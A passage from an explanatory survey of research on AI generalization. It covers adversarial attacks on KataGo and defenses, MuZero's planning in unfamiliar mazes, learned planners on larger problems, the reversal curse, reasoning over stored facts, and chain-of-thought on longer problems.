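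Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses, starting with later versions of Wu's. They trained new opponents against KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had much more practice with rings. One new opponent won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, using a trick that did not depend on rings. It induced KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, in a place where a rule against repeating positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. Wu added examples of this trick and of a new ring attack to the training data, and by May 2024 those two opponents won 0 and 3 percent of games in similar tests. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring opponent, which beat the May 2024 network in most games.

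For their second defense, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat every earlier opponent when it had at least 16 visits, but the last opponent still won often. The table gives the win rates of new ring opponents against the retrained networks.

| Retrained network | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
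|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

The opponents in the first two rows took 13 and 9 percent as much computation to train as the networks they beat, and the opponent in the last row took 26 percent. The nine rounds of retraining also made the network weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo network won 66 percent of its games against the retrained one when both used 4,096 visits.

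To compare these results with the usual benefit of search, Tseng and colleagues played each network against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. Extra search raised a network's win rate more slowly against the strongest trained opponents than against its own copy, though it worked well against some weaker attacks. After the nine rounds, another new opponent won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4 percent with 4,096. Retraining and search can therefore reinforce each other, at least when the remaining traps are short.

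The third defense changed the architecture. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from nearby points on the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and they estimate that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. The original ring opponent, with no further training, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the opponent won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, so convolution can't be the whole cause. The result is weak evidence about how much training an attack needs, because the transformer had received less training than the opponent.

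The ring attacks that beat the retrained networks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. These differences matter little to a human, who can defend against every version of the attack by capturing the inner group in time. The retrained networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

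A larger collection of attacks might fill more of these gaps, but finding attacks takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the KataGo result as an example of weakness in strong game-playing programs. It also describes MADRID, a method that uses less computation and looks for situations an agent handles badly, without training an opponent. In May 2024, KataGo's developers began to release larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test, so the win rates they reported may not apply to current versions.

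## Planning agents in new mazes and larger puzzles

KataGo's developers could program the rules of Go into its search. For most tasks nobody can supply such rules, so a planner has to learn to predict the results of its actions, and its predictions may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known planner of this kind, DeepMind's MuZero. It learns a policy, a value function and a model of its world, and runs its tree search inside that model.

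### How MuZero plans

MuZero's network has three parts. A representation function $h$ turns recent observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$, such as the last few screens of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action $a$, then predicts the immediate reward $r$ and the next hidden state. A prediction function $f$ gives the policy $p$ and the value $v$ for any hidden state:

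$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad p^k,v^k=f(s^k)$$

Here $k$ counts imagined steps. MuZero can apply $g$ repeatedly to follow a sequence of actions without taking any of them. The search works much like KataGo's, except that it explores imagined states. MuZero used 800 simulations (the equivalent of KataGo's visits) per move in board games and 50 per decision in Atari video games.

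To train the network, the algorithm feeds the actions from a stretch of recorded play into $g$ for five steps and compares the predictions with what happened. It adjusts the weights so that the predicted reward moves toward the reward received, and the policy moves toward the proportions in which the search tried each action. In Atari, the value moves toward the rewards of the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows them. In board games, it moves toward the final result. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real screen or board, as long as it supports these three predictions.

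In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, but its learned model still worked as well as the true rules in searches of up to 10 seconds. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the gains leveled off at around 100 simulations. The policy already played well without search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest it had "learned to internalise the benefits of search".

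### Search in training and search at test

MuZero can use search to compute the targets that its policy learns from, to choose actions while gathering training data, and to choose actions at test time. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these uses by training variants of MuZero on eight tasks. The tasks were two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man called Minipacman, Go on a small board, three tasks with simulated bodies, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck.

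| Variant | Search for learning targets | Search for gathering data | Search at test | Median strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

On this scale an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100. The variants that did not use search to compute learning targets still used the model to look one step ahead.

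Most of the benefit of search came through training, and dropping it at test time lowered strength by only about 10 points at the median. But two tasks depended heavily on search at test time. Without it, strength was 55.5 percent in Go and 32.6 percent in Acrobot, where the agent swings up and balances a double pendulum. The Atari game Hero showed no loss.

These agents faced the same tasks in training and testing, so the percentages measure performance on familiar tasks. Even on those tasks, a larger search was not reliably better. With 625 simulations per decision, the median reward was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number.

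### New mazes

Hamrick and colleagues used Minipacman to test agents in unfamiliar situations. A program generated mazes by carving corridors and then removing some of the walls at random. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 of these mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator and on a hand-made maze similar to the one in Ms. Pacman. The hand-made maze was out of distribution, but agents trained directly on it could score highly.

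With the learned model, extra search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance fell sharply. The pattern was much the same in both kinds of new maze, so the hand-made layout can't be the main reason for the fall. More likely, long searches take the model beyond what it was trained to do. MuZero normally used 10 simulations per decision in this game, and the model was trained to predict only five steps ahead. Larger searches follow longer imagined sequences, and small errors accumulate along them.

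The researchers then replaced the learned model with the game's own simulator, keeping the same policy and value function. Search now helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, and reward began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. But reward leveled off far below what agents achieved after training directly on the test maze.

### Why breadth-first search collapsed

Hamrick and colleagues found a more extreme example of search hurting performance when they replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action one step ahead before looking two steps ahead. Their version ignored the policy and chose the action with the highest value found. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with a correct simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to score the result of each of the five actions once, but taking the highest-scoring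 action did far worse than following the policy without searching.

This happens because the value function learned mostly from situations the policy leads to. Its errors are larger after actions the policy would almost never take, and breadth-first search examines all of those actions and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose one of five actions is good, and the value function has a 20 percent chance of rating each bad action above it. If the errors are independent, the search picks a bad action $1-0.8^4=59$ percent of the time.

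MuZero's usual search mostly avoids these errors because the policy guides it toward familiar actions. A large enough search eventually tries unfamiliar actions, which would explain the fall at 3,125 simulations. KataGo's misjudgment of rings is also a value error, but in that case an opponent steered the game toward the positions it misjudged.

Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning faces a dilemma. If the policy and value function do not generalize to a new setting, search guided by them will not do well either, even with an accurate model. If they do generalize, the agent could just follow the policy, and it is unclear why it needs to search with a model.

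*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up co-authored by Hamrick, was more favorable to MuZero. It trained agents on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on new levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, MuZero scored 0.50, while a closely matched agent that learned the value of each action and did no planning scored 0.36. Training this second agent to learn a model as well, without using it to plan, raised its score to 0.45. Nearly two thirds of MuZero's advantage may therefore have come from learning to make predictions. The rest came from planning, but the experiment does not separate planning in training from planning at test. Adding another prediction task in training raised MuZero's score to 0.64.

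A change of goal was much harder. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, then tested it on new tasks with the same arm. Its success rate was 77 percent on the training tasks and 18 percent on the new ones, compared with 11 percent on the new tasks for the agent without planning. MuZero's model predicts rewards for the tasks it was trained on, so searching with it is of limited use on other tasks.

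### From small puzzles to large ones

*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the dilemma because it runs the same trained weights with and without search. Each problem includes a description of its objects, possible actions and goal, so the search uses the exact rules. Only the function $Q(s,a)$ is learned. It estimates how many steps a solution would need if it began with action $a$ in state $s$, written as a negative number so that higher is better. The network can handle any number of objects, so the researchers could train it on small problems and test it on much larger ones of the same kind.

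During training, the search keeps a list of state-action pairs it could explore next and always takes the pair with the highest

$$f(s,a)=g(s)+2\,Q(s,a)$$

where $g(s)$ is minus the number of steps taken to reach $s$. The solutions and dead ends it finds serve as training data for $Q$, and the improved $Q$ guides later searches. At test, the agent can simply take the action with the highest $Q$ at every step, or it can run the search again.

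The researchers used ten kinds of problem from a 2023 planning competition, with 90 test problems of each kind. They limited the search to 10,000 expansions (explored pairs) or one hour per problem. The percentages solved for six of the ten kinds appear below. LAMA is a conventional planner with no learned parts.

| Problem | Largest in training | Largest at test | Without search | With search | LAMA |
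|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 objects | 488 objects | 100 | 79 | 61 |
| Spanner | 28 objects | 833 objects | 100 | 27 | 33 |
| Transport | 34 objects | 453 objects | 73 | 57 | 77 |
| Satellite | 27 objects | 596 objects | 61 | 33 | 100 |
| Floortile | 9 × 3 grid | 34 × 28 grid | 20 | 28 | 13 |
| Sokoban | 11 × 11 grid | 99 × 99 grid | 14 | 32 | 44 |

The network did better without search on eight of the ten kinds of problem. Aichmüller and colleagues explain that it remained good at ranking the actions available in one state, but its scores became less comparable between states. Following the policy requires only the ranking, while search also uses the scores to choose which of many distant states to explore next.

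A network can rank the actions in a state correctly even when its estimates are wrong. Suppose that in each state $s$ the estimates are all off by the same amount $b(s)$, so that $\hat Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)+b(s)$. The best action in that state still has the highest estimate, however large $b(s)$ is. But the search also compares different states, and differences in $b(s)$ can change their order. Say the search has reached two states, each after 10 steps. The first is 100 steps from the goal, and the network estimates 110. The second is 104 steps away, and the network estimates 95. Their priorities are $-10-2\cdot110=-230$ and $-10-2\cdot95=-200$, so the search explores the second state first, although it is farther from the goal. On a large problem, the search can use up its budget on such detours.

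The experiment favored the policy in two ways. First, the researchers trained the network five times on each kind of problem and kept the version that solved the most validation problems without search. Averaged over all five versions, the policy's lead in Blocksworld shrank to 83 percent against 72. The standard deviation was 24 points without search and only 4 with it, so the results with search varied much less between versions. Second, the search had limited time. In the hardest problem of one kind, the agent has 46.7 million possible first actions, and many searches ran out of time.

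### Where search rescues a weak policy

Search did far better on puzzles where one mistake can make the level unsolvable. On 1,000 new Sokoban levels with the same board size as in training, the policy alone solved 681, while search with the same weights solved all 1,000 after an average of 207 expansions. The policy's solutions averaged about 34 moves. If every mistake made a level unsolvable, a policy that chose correctly 98.9 percent of the time would solve about 69 percent of levels of that length, since $0.989^{34}\approx0.69$. So a policy can choose well on nearly every move in new levels and still fail about a third of them. Search can abandon a line that leads to a dead end before the agent moves.

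The gap was even wider in PushWorld, a more complicated object-pushing game. Aichmüller and colleagues trained on generated puzzles and tested on hand-made ones with larger and more varied shapes. Of the 63 puzzles they could use, the policy alone solved 5 and search solved 48. LAMA solved 60, but it needed about 30 times as many expansions.

These results weaken the dilemma. In Blocksworld the policy generalizes and search is unnecessary, as Hamrick and colleagues would expect. In PushWorld the policy alone is nearly useless on the new puzzles, but the same weights can guide a successful search. That search had the exact rules and could run for up to 100,000 expansions or five hours per puzzle, so it could work with much poorer guidance than a robot that has to act quickly with a learned model.

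Search can't help if it solves no training problems for the network to learn from. On a 5 × 5 sliding-tile puzzle, it solved none, so the network learned nothing useful and solved no test problems, with or without search.

Earlier work supports the idea that some policies carry over to larger problems without search. Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas (2020), in *Generalized Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on Blocksworld problems with 4 blocks and tested it on problems with 5 to 100. A simple rule solves Blocksworld at any size: put every block on the floor, then build the towers from the bottom up. The network needed little or no search in Blocksworld and three other kinds of problem, but it failed to generalize in a fifth, Logistics, where packages share trucks and airplanes. Rivlin and colleagues suspect that the policy kept switching between unfinished deliveries,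 and that moving a truck for one package interfered with delivering another.

Generalization also depends on how the network learns. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) reports that, of two networks trained on the same optimal plans, the one that scored actions directly fit its training data well but generalized poorly to larger problems. The one that scored the state after each action did much better, although a later change in training put direct scoring of actions ahead.

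All these policies were tested on the kinds of problem they were trained on. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), a small language model trained on planning problems produced no valid plans for two new kinds of problem. It wrote actions in the correct form and rarely broke the rules, but its plans went in circles or wandered without approaching the goal.

### Planning with uncertain predictions

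When the rules and evaluations are both learned, a search can find a plan that has a better predicted score but performs worse. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) tested a planner on a simulated task where a robot pushes a block into place. The planner succeeded in 9 of 16 cases when it could improve a decision 4 times, in 8 cases with 8 improvements, and in 7 with 12. In one case, extra improvements lowered the predicted score (lower is better) from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. Every change in outcome came from a single starting scene, so the experiment shows that this can happen but provides little evidence of how often.

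Choosing among ready-made plans has a similar weakness. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), robots had 16 candidate plans for each decision. Picking a plan at random succeeded 50.2 percent of the time, and picking the one with the highest learned value succeeded 51.6 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Always picking the best plan would have succeeded 59.4 percent of the time. Adding more candidates would help little if the robot can't tell which ones are good.

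A planner may avoid some of these failures if it can allow for unreliable estimates. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds search to agents with fixed weights and penalizes value estimates that are likely to be unreliable. This search improved the agents' navigation over long distances. The paper also identifies a measure, computed from the planned path alone, that predicts before the agent moves whether search will help.

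### A network that learned to search

In all the experiments above, people wrote the search procedure and training produced the parts that guide it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) instead studied a Sokoban network with no search code and no separate model of the game, trained by reinforcement learning on 250 million moves. The network runs its internal computation three times before each move and carries the results forward to the next move, so it can keep working on a problem as it plays.

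Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could predict, from the agent's internal activity, whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced some that turned out to be blocked. The researchers compare this to a two-way search that explores many routes in parallel.

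To test whether the network acts on these plans, the researchers edited its internal activity in levels where the agent could take a short or a long route and would normally take the short one. When they edited the final layer to favor the long route, the agent walked that way in 98.8 percent of trials. In other levels, it pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random edits of similar strength succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of trials, respectively.

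The network also benefits from more computation at inference. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Its internal plans became more accurate, and it solved some levels it otherwise failed. This benefit emerged at about the same time in training as the plans.

Weights can store a search procedure as well as answers, which is one reason some researchers worry that a trained network could contain an optimizer with its own goals. This also complicates the comparison with MuZero, because a network may still search internally after its external search is removed. Bush and colleagues show the Sokoban network forming plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appear or disappear during play. These are individual examples without success rates, so they don't show whether a learned search handles unfamiliar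 puzzles as well as a programmed one.

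## Learned facts: reasoning over them or training on more versions of them

A language model can store a fact in its weights and still be unable to use it to answer a question that requires the fact in a different form from the one in its training data. To address this, developers can add more versions of each fact to the training data or have the model reason about its stored facts before answering.

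### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described the best-known failure of this kind. They made up facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, meaning they continued training the finished model on new data. The name always came before the description for 30 of the celebrities, and after it for another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order.

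The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly. For the last column, the researchers put the fact in the model's input along with three worked examples of reversal, instead of fine-tuning the model.

| Order of the fact | Learned in training, asked in the same order | Learned in training, asked in reverse | Placed in the input, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
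| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The 50 percent is partly due to the scoring, because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name. Scoring is a less likely explanation for the zeros, because when a question contained the description, the fine-tuned model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did a small model trained on 40,000 documents.

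The training data also included 30 celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents. A model could have learned from these that such facts can be reversed and applied this to the other celebrities, but it didn't.

The effect is milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even with ten tries per question. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders GPT-4's training data stated these facts, and the model may have learned to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

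The likely cause is the training objective. A sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to predict B after A, but not A after B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forward and backward, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Their models did far better on reversals, but the two directions may still be separate pieces of knowledge. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that other training methods that reduce the reversal curse work only if they train the model to predict A itself. Inside the networks, the forward and reverse versions of a fact looked like two distinct entries rather than one that the model could read in either direction.

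### The same documents in the input or in the weights

Using information in the input without changing the weights is called in-context learning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared it with fine-tuning on the same documents, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. On the invented celebrities, the model reversed facts almost perfectly with the whole dataset in its input, but almost never after fine-tuning.

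They also built a larger test from real relations among 110 categories of animals and objects. They replaced the important words with nonsense (dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony") so that the model could not use what it had already learned about dogs. In-context learning still did better than fine-tuning overall, but by a smaller margin. It hardly helped on the hardest questions, which were about categories with only one fact in the training data. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in this test, perhaps because the model could infer the answer indirectly from related facts.

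In-context learning also has weaknesses. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, its accuracy on reversals fell considerably. On the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the input because performance fell as the input grew. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some question types with the documents in its input than after fine-tuning on them.

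Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve the training data, a method called augmentation. A model rephrased and reversed individual sentences. With the full dataset in its input, it also wrote out what followed from each document in combination with the others. Fine-tuning on the original documents plus these additions, a form of distillation, often beat in-context learning.

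### Training a model to reason about stored facts

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) compared augmentation with reasoning at inference. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already had general training in reasoning, and a simpler version of the nonsense world. This version had 50 copies of a seven-category tree, each with different invented names, for a total of 350 categories.

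They wrote 7,140 documents about this world and another 7,140 about a second one. The second world's tree had the same shape but new names, and five of its seven categories had a different kind of property, such as an ability instead of an attribute. They fine-tuned on both sets of documents. Any data they added and anything they did after fine-tuning concerned only the first world, so the second one tests whether each method carries over to facts it was never applied to.

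The reasoning model went through two more stages of training. First, a separate teacher model wrote reasoning traces for 10 questions. The researchers gave the teacher the right answers, told it to write as if it were discovering them, and discarded any trace that ended in a wrong answer. They instructed the teacher to start from the subject of the question, recall only facts about that subject, and then do the same for whatever those facts mentioned. If this led nowhere, the teacher was to propose candidates and check them one at a time. It was also told to make some confident mistakes and then correct them.

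After fine-tuning the model on these traces, Chaudhry and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on 974 questions, rewarding correct answers. Each world's questions opened with their own phrase. This kept entities from the second world out of the rewarded traces, so the model didn't get extra practice with them there.

They compared this model with two kinds of model that answered without reasoning, one fine-tuned on the plain documents and the other on augmented documents. Reinforcement learning can improve factual answers even when a model writes no reasoning trace, so they also applied it to both of these. It helped both considerably, and the main comparison uses the improved versions. They also compared against the model with all the documents in its input.

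The questions fell into five types. The examples below use real words in place of the invented ones.

| Type of question | Relevant facts in training | Question | Path through the trained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogism | Dogs are mammals. Mammals are warm-blooded. | What are dogs like? | Dogs → mammals → warm-blooded |
| Reversal with another route | Dogs are mammals. Mammals include carnivores. Carnivores include dogs. | What do mammals include? | Mammals → carnivores → dogs |
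| Strict reversal | Dogs are mammals. | What do mammals include? | None |
| Little-known category as subject | Beagles are dogs. Dogs are mammals. Mammals are warm-blooded. | What are beagles like? | Beagles → dogs → mammals → warm-blooded |
| Little-known category as answer | Beagles are dogs. | What do dogs include? | None |

The model had to list every correct answer. The main score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of listed answers that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of correct answers that the model lists:

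$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Some of the correct answers appeared in the training documents, so a model could get a decent F1 score while missing the one that had to be inferred. The researchers therefore also measured recall on the held-out answers alone, which supported the same conclusions.

### Added data stays with its facts

On the first world, reasoning did much better than augmentation on the three types of question that have a path through the trained facts. On syllogisms, it did nearly as well as the model with every document in its input. Augmentation did slightly better on strict reversals. Chaudhry and colleagues think the added data probably contained the test answers. Rewriting "dogs are mammals" in as many ways as possible will eventually produce "mammals include dogs", which is the kind of answer the reversal test requires.

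On the second world, the augmented model did no better than the one fine-tuned on plain documents. The reasoning model did about as well as it had on the first. On strict reversals, it now clearly beat the augmented model, but in-context learning was still far ahead.

Suppose the first world contains the facts about dogs and the second contains "oaks are trees" and "trees have roots". Augmentation adds "dogs are warm-blooded" to the training data, so the model can then give that answer directly. The model can't do the same for "oaks have roots", because nobody added that fact and training on dogs doesn't teach it. The reasoning model recalls that oaks are trees, writes this down, and then recalls that trees have roots. It recalls each fact in the direction it learned it, and the written trace connects them. The same procedure works for dogs and oaks because it depends on how the facts are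 linked and hardly at all on their subject.

Augmentation failed on the second world much as it did when Berglund and colleagues presented facts about 30 celebrities in both orders. In both experiments, extra versions of some facts did not help with the others. This would be expected if networks store the two directions as separate entries, as Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest, because each new version would add an entry and leave the rest unchanged.

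### Guessing and checking

A strict reversal gives the reasoning model no chain to follow. Training on names followed by descriptions teaches the model how probable each description is, given a name. The question asks for the opposite, and Bayes' rule relates the two:

$$P(\text{name}\mid\text{description})=\frac{P(\text{description}\mid\text{name})\,P(\text{name})}{\sum_{n}P(\text{description}\mid n)\,P(n)}$$

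In principle, the weights contain everything on the right-hand side, as long as the model can produce the names at all. But the sum runs over every name $n$, so evaluating it is like using a paper phone book to find out whose number you have, which is hard because the entries are listed by name.

The reasoning model answers a reversed question by proposing a name, recalling that person's description in the direction it learned, and checking whether the description fits. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on the invented celebrities, with 120 names in training and 30 held out for the reversed questions. They also trained the model to produce names from the list at random, so that it could propose them. The plain fine-tuned model failed completely, even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model found some of the answers. Its accuracy was low on a single attempt and rose with more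 attempts, but stayed below that of in-context learning. The researchers left augmentation out of this test because reversed copies of the facts would have contained the answers.

This is still more than earlier work suggested. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had found that language models could not do this kind of reversed search even with chain of thought.

In one successful trace, the model was asked about a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It considered and rejected 22 other people before reaching the right answer, Dominic Mullins. Along the way, it credited two people with the same series of mystery novels and two archaeologists with unearthing the same lost city. Each description was meant to fit only one person, so the model probably misremembered at least one person in each pair.

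Such mistakes matter because the search involves so many checks. Suppose a model goes through 120 names in random order and answers with the first one that seems to fit. It accepts the right name 90 percent of the time and each wrong name 2 percent of the time, independently. The right name may come after any number $k$ of wrong ones, from 0 to 119, so the chance of a correct answer is

$$0.9\times\frac{1}{120}\sum_{k=0}^{119}0.98^{k}\approx 0.34$$

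The chance rises to about 80 percent if the false acceptance rate is 0.2 percent, and falls to about 4 percent if the rate stays at 2 percent but there are 1,200 names. Guessing and checking therefore gets worse as the number of stored facts grows, unless the model can first narrow down the candidates, as it often can for real facts. Someone trying to recall the first woman in space can start with cosmonauts, but diving gives no clue to the name Dominic Mullins.

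When the facts are in the input, none of this is necessary, because the model can find the description there and read off the name next to it.

### How much of the gain came from reasoning at inference

The reasoning model's advantage came partly from training. Its weights contained both the facts and a procedure for using them, which it had learned from the teacher's traces and from reinforcement learning. Only the trace was computed anew for each question. The experiment therefore compares training a model on more conclusions with training it in a better way to reach them. The learned procedure carried over to new facts, but it needs extra computation at inference to work.

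The baselines also had reinforcement learning, so that stage alone can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't include a model that learned the facts and then reasoned about them using only the skills Gemini 2.5 Flash already had. It therefore doesn't show how much of the gain required the special training and how much would have come from writing any trace at all.

Experiments on real facts suggest that some of the benefit of reasoning needs no special training. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models recalled a fact at least once in a given number of attempts. Reasoning raised this rate for every model and every set of questions, and the gap often widened with more attempts, so reasoning helped models recall facts that they didn't recall by repeated guessing. Less capable models gained more, probably because they store many facts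 that they can't retrieve directly. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, the paper attributes the benefit to reasoning traces bringing up related topics and giving the network more computation, whatever the text contains.

The second source also appears in models that write no reasoning. The forum post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that newer models can combine two or three real-world facts in an immediate answer. On questions that needed two facts, accuracy rose smoothly when the input contained filler, such as counting up to 300, or repeated the question several times. Real facts are an easier case than invented ones, though, because the training data may mention them in many forms and sometimes already combined.

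Training a model to reason can help less on new questions when they differ more from the training questions. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about their stored knowledge on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Performance improved by 9.9 percent on TriviaQA and by 4.2, 2.1, 0.6 and 3.0 percent on four other question sets, an average of about a quarter of the TriviaQA gain. The sets may differ in how much room they leave for improvement, and reasoning can't recall a fact that the weights don't contain. Still, the drop contrasts with the near-complete transfer between the two nonsense worlds, which shared the same tree shape and kinds of question.

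Ma and Hewitt also found that telling models to think step by step improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics. They conclude that reasoning models, whose training concentrates on tasks like mathematics, don't use reasoning to recall learned facts as well as they could. For example, a model that plans proofs well may not list Australia's major cities before trying to name its capital.

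The test on the second world also puts augmentation at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a developer who has the new documents can augment them too, and the results of Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this would help. But it is hard to know which conclusions to write down. The 7,140 documents about one world form about 25 million pairs, most of them unrelated, and the developer has to find the related ones before any question is asked. A reasoning model only has to find the connection that the current question needs, but it has to find it again each time the question comes up. For strict reversals, a developer who still has the documents would do better to search them and put the relevant ones in the model's input.

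## Problems longer than those in training: written reasoning against direct answers

Chaudhry and colleagues tested chains of facts with only two or three links. A proof or a long calculation can take hundreds of steps, more than any example in a model's training. The model can write out the steps or answer directly, and either approach may fail as problems get longer.

### Reusing one learned step

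Someone who can add two digits and a carry can add numbers of any length on paper, because every column repeats the same task. A model that has learned this step from 10-digit sums could in principle add 50-digit numbers by writing out each column. It would need a function of all 100 digits to answer directly, and it never learned one in training.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, turned this argument into a mathematical bound. In their example, a model learns to translate from English to French and from French to German. It can then translate English to German by writing the French first, although it has never seen an English sentence paired with a German one.

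Suppose a problem takes $T$ steps, and in each step the model writes $k$ tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Let $z_{i-1}$ be the model's input before step $i$, and $\Delta z_i$ the correct text for that step. The loss $\mathcal L$ is a penalty that rises as the model $\psi$ gives the correct tokens lower probability, up to a maximum of $B$. The average loss at step $i$ is

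$$R_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L(\psi(z_{i-1}),\Delta z_i)\big]$$

where the average covers the inputs that come up in correct solutions. Liang and colleagues proved that the average loss on the final answer satisfies

$$R_{\text{final}}\ \le\ \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i$$

So a model with a low enough loss on every step will also do well on the whole problem, even if its training included no complete solution to that kind of problem.

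The proof assumes that the model always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability. When that token is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on it is at least $\log 2$, or at least $(\log 2)/k$ when averaged over the step's $k$ tokens. The chance of an error at step $i$ is therefore at most $kR_i/\log 2$. The sum of these bounds limits the probability that any step goes wrong, and $B$ limits the loss if one does. For example, if each step is a single token with an average loss of 0.001, the chance of an error is at most 0.14 percent per step and 14 percent over 100 steps.

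The sum of the step losses normally grows with the number of steps, $T$. Liang and colleagues constructed a task in which every error reaches the final answer, so no bound based only on step losses can avoid this growth in general. The error due to limited training data grows more slowly. It is proportional to $\sqrt{T/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples for each step, because a single network learns from the examples of all the steps.

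The bound also requires the input before each step to contain everything the model needs for that step, and the steps themselves to be familiar. If step $i$ has the distribution $Q_i$ in training and $D_i$ in the new problem, the sum in the bound gains the extra term

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ \sup_{\psi}\ \big|R_{D_i}(\psi)-R_{Q_i}(\psi)\big|$$

where $\sup$ takes the largest difference for any network of the kind considered. This can be a demanding condition. The fortieth column of a sum needs the same arithmetic as the fourth, but the model has to find the right two digits in a much longer text, and it may never have practiced that.

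In experiments with symbol sequences and grade-school math problems, Liang and colleagues found that models trained on written steps could generalize from shorter chains to longer ones, while models trained without the steps could not. It was crucial that the written steps explicitly state the current intermediate result, which fits the condition that the input must contain everything the next step needs.

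### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model that writes out its reasoning gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. It will complete 20 steps correctly 82 percent of the time and 100 steps 37 percent of the time. If the same model is right 60 percent of the time when it answers directly, whatever the length of the problem, then direct answers are more accurate than written reasoning on problems of more than about 50 steps.

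A model can do better if it checks each step and goes back when it finds an error. Let $e$ be the chance of an error in one attempt at a step, and $c$ the chance that the check catches it, after which the model tries the step again. The chance that an error remains is

$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}$$

The table applies this with $e=0.01$.

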